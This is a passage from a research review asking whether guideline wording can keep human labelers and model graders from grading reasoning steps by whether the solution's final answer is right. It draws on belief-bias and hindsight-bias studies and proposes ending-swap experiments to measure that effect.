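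*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* gives more information about disputed cases by publishing them in a separate collection with every labeler's written reasons. If fewer than three of the five labelers agreed on any one label for a step's logic or its support from a source, the whole answer went into this collection. About 18% of the answers did, and the main benchmark excludes them. Readers can use the written reasons to find out whether a labeler overlooked an error, supplied a missing premise or applied a different standard.

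## Whether wording can stop labelers from judging by likely success

A guideline can tell labelers to ignore how a solution ends. To test whether they can, researchers could have people grade the same steps under different instructions, or with the ending hidden, shown or swapped. No published experiment seems to have done this. The closest human evidence comes from psychology experiments on logical arguments, and a few recent experiments changed what model graders knew about the answer. Together, these experiments suggest that wording can weaken an answer's influence but probably can't remove it.

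### People who judge an argument by its conclusion

*Belief bias* is the tendency to accept an argument as valid because its conclusion is believable. Psychologists usually study it with syllogisms, short arguments with two premises and a conclusion. One example is "All flowers fade; all roses fade; so all roses are flowers." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. If all curtains fade, the same reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that all curtains are flowers.

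In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983), people judged valid and invalid syllogisms with believable and unbelievable conclusions. For instance, it is believable that some addictive things are not cigarettes, but not that some cigarettes are not addictive. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, give the share of arguments that people called valid in the first experiment:

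| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

People accepted invalid arguments as often as valid ones when the conclusion was believable. They also rejected more than half of the valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. A labeler with the same bias would approve unsound steps in solutions that reach the right answer and reject sound steps in solutions that don't.

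According to *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias* (Macchi, Poli and colleagues, 2019), the experimenters did ask participants whether the conclusion could be logically deduced, and told them to assume that the information in the passage was true. Macchi and colleagues suspect that mentioning truth confused people who didn't clearly distinguish it from validity.

Newstead, Pollard and colleagues (1992) concluded in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* that people test a conclusion by imagining a situation that fits the premises. If the conclusion is believable and holds in that situation, they don't look for another in which it fails. Labelers who know that a solution reached the right answer might similarly stop looking for errors.

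### What stronger instructions changed

In the last of their five experiments, Newstead and colleagues gave people long instructions explaining how logic works and what validity and necessity mean. People were to reject any conclusion unless they were "absolutely sure" that it was valid. Evans, Newstead and colleagues (1994) tried the same instructions again in *Debiasing by instruction*. Macchi and colleagues compare the results for arguments with believable conclusions:

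| Study | Valid arguments accepted | Invalid arguments rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1983, ordinary instructions | 92% | 8% |
| 1992, long instructions | 75% | 83% |
| 1994, same long instructions | 81% | 56% |

The rise from 8% to 83% overstates the effect of the instructions, because the 1992 control group, which didn't receive them, already rejected 50% of the invalid arguments. People who got the long instructions also accepted fewer valid arguments than people had in 1983. Telling them to reject whatever they weren't sure of may have made them more reluctant to accept any argument.

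*Debiasing by instruction* (1994) found that belief bias persisted when the instructions emphasized logical necessity, in its first experiment and in an exact replication of the earlier procedure. In a third experiment, elaborate instructions that didn't mention logical necessity reduced the bias significantly. The paper concludes that detailed instructions can reduce belief bias but not eliminate it.

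Macchi and colleagues got a larger change from a much shorter instruction. They showed humanities students the argument about roses and varied only the question that followed it. This is how many students correctly rejected the conclusion:

| Question | No logic course | Logic course |
|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow from the premises? | 4% | 10% |
| Can you infer it by the criteria of logic? | 41% | 67% |
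| Does it necessarily follow? | 66% | 77% |

A university course in logic made no significant difference to how students answered the ordinary question. Macchi and colleagues conclude that most students could judge the argument but hadn't understood that the question was about strict logic. This is encouraging for guideline writers, who can easily supply a clearer question. It also suggests that hiring labelers with mathematics degrees won't make up for an unclear question.

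However, a third of the students without logic training still accepted the argument when the question included "necessarily". The students also saw only this one invalid argument with the new questions, so anyone who became more inclined to say no would have seemed to reason better.

### Better judgment or more rejections

An instruction can make people correctly reject more invalid arguments either by helping them distinguish valid arguments from invalid ones or by making them reject more arguments of both kinds. Psychologists separate these effects with *signal detection theory*, which assumes that people sense how strong each argument is and accept any argument above some threshold. If believing a conclusion only changes the threshold, belief bias is a *response bias*, and people distinguish valid from invalid arguments equally well whether or not they believe the conclusion.

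There is good evidence that when people believe a conclusion, the main effect is that they need less evidence to accept the argument for it. Trippas and colleagues reanalyzed 22 studies with 993 participants and found that, in general, the believability of a conclusion did not affect how well people distinguished valid from invalid arguments. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, found similar results in two new experiments.

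The instructions may also have worked mainly by moving the threshold. Crane (2015) reports in *Debiasing Reasoning* that Heit and Rotello repeated the instruction experiment in 2014 and found that the wording changed response bias but not reasoning.

If an answer affects step labels in this way, a stricter guideline could make matters worse. Suppose the perceived strength of sound steps averages 1.5 and that of unsound steps averages 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. Labelers accept anything above 0.2 when the final answer is right and anything above 0.8 when it is wrong. A stricter guideline then raises both thresholds by 0.5. These invented numbers give the following approval rates:

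| Steps and guideline | Right answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound, original | 42% | 21% | 21 points |
| Unsound, stricter | 24% | 10% | 14 points |
| Sound, original | 90% | 76% | 14 points |
| Sound, stricter | 79% | 58% | 21 points |

Under the stricter guideline, the labelers are no better at telling sound steps from unsound ones, and the answer influences their grades for sound steps more than before. A developer who checked only unsound steps would think the guideline had worked.

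The dispute isn't fully settled. Trippas and colleagues also found that the effect of belief differs between people. Crane describes earlier work in which belief did affect accuracy, except where sophisticated reasoning was unlikely because the arguments were simple, time was short or participants had lower cognitive ability. Those exceptions mostly don't apply to expert labelers working through a long proof, so an answer might affect both how well they reason and how readily they approve a step.

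### How a solution step differs from a syllogism

People in a syllogism experiment have beliefs about the conclusion they are judging, but a labeler who knows the final answer may know nothing directly about the step they are judging, which could be ten lines earlier. This distance might make the answer easier to ignore.

On the other hand, a wrong final answer is evidence that some step is wrong, whereas believability was no guide to validity in the 1983 experiments. Half of the believable conclusions there followed from their premises and half didn't. Ignoring useful evidence seems harder than ignoring an irrelevant clue. Labelers also can't follow the usual advice to disregard what they know about the world, because local validity requires each step to be true, while a syllogism can be valid even if every line is false.

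*Hindsight bias*, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable after learning it, is closer to the labeler's situation. According to Crane's review, telling people about a bias and asking them to resist it doesn't work, as in one of the classic hindsight studies. Asking people to imagine that the alternatives had happened did reduce hindsight bias. A guideline could apply this by telling labelers to ask, before rejecting a step in a failed solution, "Would I accept this line if the answer had come out right?"

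### Model graders with altered answers

Model graders are much easier to test repeatedly with different information. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, a separate study from the one on false steps in right-answer physics solutions. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, marked answers to 1,151 school and university physics questions under three conditions: with no solution to consult, with the official solution, and with a false one.

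Official solutions brought the models' marks closer to those of human markers. False solutions made the marks less accurate, which shows that the models relied on the solution they were given. But the models still ranked the answers in much the same order as people did, which looks more like a shift in the threshold for awarding marks than a loss of the ability to tell better answers from worse ones. Most of the questions were worth only one or two marks, so the experiment doesn't show how a false solution affects the grades for individual steps.

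*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found the opposite mistake in model graders. When the researchers replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong names, the graders often relied on facts they had already learned instead of marking against the reference as they were supposed to. Their reliability dropped sharply. The difference may arise because a reference answer overrides a model's learned facts less easily than its judgment of a physics derivation. Common changes to the prompt didn't solve the problem, which is some direct evidence that wording doesn't control which information a model grader uses.

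Graders can also find an error and then not lower the score enough for it. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compared model graders' scores for students' solutions with experts' scores and found that the graders tended to be lenient when a solution looked plausible or ended correctly. In two of the cases it discusses, the grader identified the student's key error and still gave too high a score. Telling such a grader to look harder for errors wouldn't help. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this problem among the known biases of model graders as "fallacy oversight", in which a grader ignores faulty steps when the final result is correct.

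Withholding the answer can make grading less accurate. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a model grader without a reference solution or marking scheme overscored proofs that deserved 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. It also scored good proofs 0.8 points higher with them than without them. The grader received both together, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the solution, and neither is the same as a bare final answer.

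*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) comes closest to testing an instruction to ignore the outcome, though it uses everyday events. Models were given 90 short situations, each with two possible outcomes, and estimated the chance of an outcome before learning what happened. In separate runs, they learned the outcome first and had to reconstruct the prediction they would have made, either with or without an instruction to set the outcome aside. The difference between a reconstruction and the original estimate shows the effect of knowing the outcome, and the difference between the two reconstructions shows the effect of the instruction.

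Jhang was mainly interested in a different remedy, which was to ask for five weighted estimates instead of one. Across several biases, 11 of 45 preplanned tests confirmed the predicted direction. Only one effect exceeded the minimum Jhang had set as meaningful, and it was an increase in error.

### What each remedy could change

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the guideline. For example, *CALM* (2026) tells its model grader to treat the stated answer as a claim to assess, and not to grade the reasoning against its own answer or an outside reference. A sentence like this could correct labelers who think the final answer should count, much as the word "necessarily" helped Macchi and colleagues' students. It is less likely to help labelers who understand the rule but can't ignore what they know.

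Requiring written reasons could prevent some bad rejections. A labeler who has to name the false statement or missing premise can't reject a step just because the solution seems to have gone wrong somewhere. But if only rejections need reasons, labelers can still accept an unsound step without explanation when the solution reaches the right answer. *The Open Proof Corpus*, a collection of graded model-written proofs, avoids this gap because its judges justified their verdicts on both correct and incorrect proofs.

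Labelers can also give a sound reason and still assign an inaccurate grade. In *Effects of training and instruction on analytic and belief-based reasoning processes*, people trained in a statistical principle showed no belief bias when they justified their view of an argument in writing, but still showed it when they used a rating scale. *RealMath-Eval* found the same mismatch in graders that named an error and then overlooked it. A developer could therefore have someone who hasn't seen the answer assign the grade from the written reasons.

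Separate questions would give labelers somewhere to record a forecast without letting it affect the grade for validity. For the step "try a third of 100" in the counting problem, a form could ask:

- Does the step state anything false or unsupported? (No, if it is only a proposal.)
- Would a competent person sensibly try it, knowing only what comes before? (Yes.)
- How likely is this solver to reach the right answer from here? (Perhaps 40%.)

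Some evaluation schemes already separate judgments of this kind. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* separates validity from utility, and *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025) scores each step's relevance and coherence separately. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) prompts a model grader to judge how much a step changes the chance of reaching the final answer the solution gave, whether right or wrong. A developer would have to change that target to measure success.

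Asking for a separate score on each quality doesn't guarantee that the qualities are judged independently, though. In *Brittlebench* (2026), a model grader scored reasoning on several dimensions, and every pair of scores had a correlation of at least 0.9. The researchers used only the overall score.

People also have trouble keeping such judgments separate. In *Logic, Beliefs, and Instruction*, participants judged conclusions by either their validity or their believability. Crane notes that logic interfered with judgments of believability, so the influence ran in both directions. In *Necessity, possibility and belief*, Evans, Handley and Harper found that people tended to reject unbelievable conclusions whether they were asked if the conclusions had to be true or only if they could be true. A developer who asks about soundness and promise separately should check that the two scores differ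 on steps designed to be sound but unpromising, or promising but unsound.

Showing labelers one step at a time prevents hindsight more reliably than a warning can. If they have to submit each grade before seeing the next step, a later failure can't affect that grade. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* applies the same restriction to model graders by showing them only the question and the preceding steps. But labelers who know that the correct answer is 67 can still notice that a solution is heading for 83. They can also guess the outcome if most of the solutions they receive are wrong, as PRM800K's labelers could.

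Hiding the final answer as well removes the most direct source of that knowledge, but only if both the solver's answer and the correct answer are hidden. *Brittlebench* removed the solver's final answer "to avoid bias" but showed its grader the correct one, so the grader could still compare it with the end of the reasoning. Labelers can also work out the answer themselves, at least on easy problems.

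On hard problems, labelers may need the help, as ProcessBench's experts did. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that a model that can't tell whether an answer is correct probably can't judge the reasoning reliably either. That seems too strong for short steps, since a labeler can check that there are 33 multiples of 3 without solving the whole problem. It is more plausible for a long proof where a labeler must know the subject to notice a missing case.

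Labelers could also choose between two candidate next steps. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) showed people two syllogisms side by side, asked which was valid, and found no sign of belief bias in its first two experiments. However, a labeler's choice would show only which step was better, and both might be wrong.

### Swapping the endings

A direct test would attach different endings to the same opening steps. For example, two solutions could both begin, "There are 50 multiples of 2. There are 33 multiples of 3." One would continue, "The 16 multiples of 6 are in both groups, so the total is 67," and the other, "So the total is 83." Each labeler would know the correct answer and see only one version of each solution. Researchers would compare grades only for the steps the versions share.

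Half the labelers would get a guideline that defines local validity. The other half would get the same guideline with an added sentence: "Do not consider whether the solution reaches the right answer." Under each instruction *i*, the *outcome effect* is

*E*ᵢ = P(approve | right ending, *i*) − P(approve | wrong ending, *i*).

Under local validity, the outcome effect should be zero. The benefit of the added sentence is how much it reduces that effect.

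Suppose the approval rates for sound steps were as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Instruction | Right ending | Wrong ending | Outcome effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition only | 90% | 70% | 20 points |
| Definition and added sentence | 88% | 78% | 10 points |

Here the added sentence halves the outcome effect, from 20 points to 10. If each of the four approval rates came from 400 independent grades, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point reduction would run from about 3 to 17 points. Because each labeler grades many steps, real grades wouldn't be fully independent, and the experiment would need more grades. If the added sentence had produced approval rates of 80% and 60%, labelers would have become stricter, but the outcome effect would still be 20 points.

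The openings should include steps that are hard to judge, such as arguments with small gaps or plans that might not work. Nearly everyone will approve "there are 50 multiples of 2" whatever the ending, so easy steps would make the effect look smaller than it is. Researchers should also report sound and unsound steps separately, because a wrong ending can help labelers find real errors. A third group of labelers who see no ending would show whether right endings raise approval or wrong ones lower it.

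### Forecasting when the ending is hidden

Labelers could still be grading steps by expected success even if the outcome effect were zero. Hiding the ending and the correct answer keeps labelers from learning how the solution turned out, but they can still forecast it from the problem and the steps so far. Two labelers who see the same opening and make the same forecast will give it the same grade, whichever ending is hidden.

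The reward model in *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* predicts success without access to later steps. A human labeler who is shown one step at a time could do the same.

A second experiment could measure forecasting by hiding the ending from all labelers and changing only what they are told about the solver. Half would read that the solver usually finishes problems like this one correctly, and half that it rarely does. Suppose the step is "test all 100 numbers one by one", and 85% of the first group approve it but only 60% of the second. The 25-point difference, again invented, would have to come from what labelers expect the solver to do next.

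This information shouldn't change a grade for local validity. It also shouldn't change a grade for expert reasonableness, if labelers are supposed to judge what a competent person might try rather than what suits this particular solver. The experiment could therefore detect whether labelers are forecasting success even if they never learn an outcome, without resolving whether judging a plan reasonable always involves some prediction.

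Labelers need to read the earlier steps to grade the current one, so developers can't prevent this kind of forecasting by hiding more of the solution. Developers could tell labelers to assume a competent person will take over after each step, or ask for the forecast in a separate question. Researchers could add either change to the second experiment to see whether the 25-point difference shrinks.
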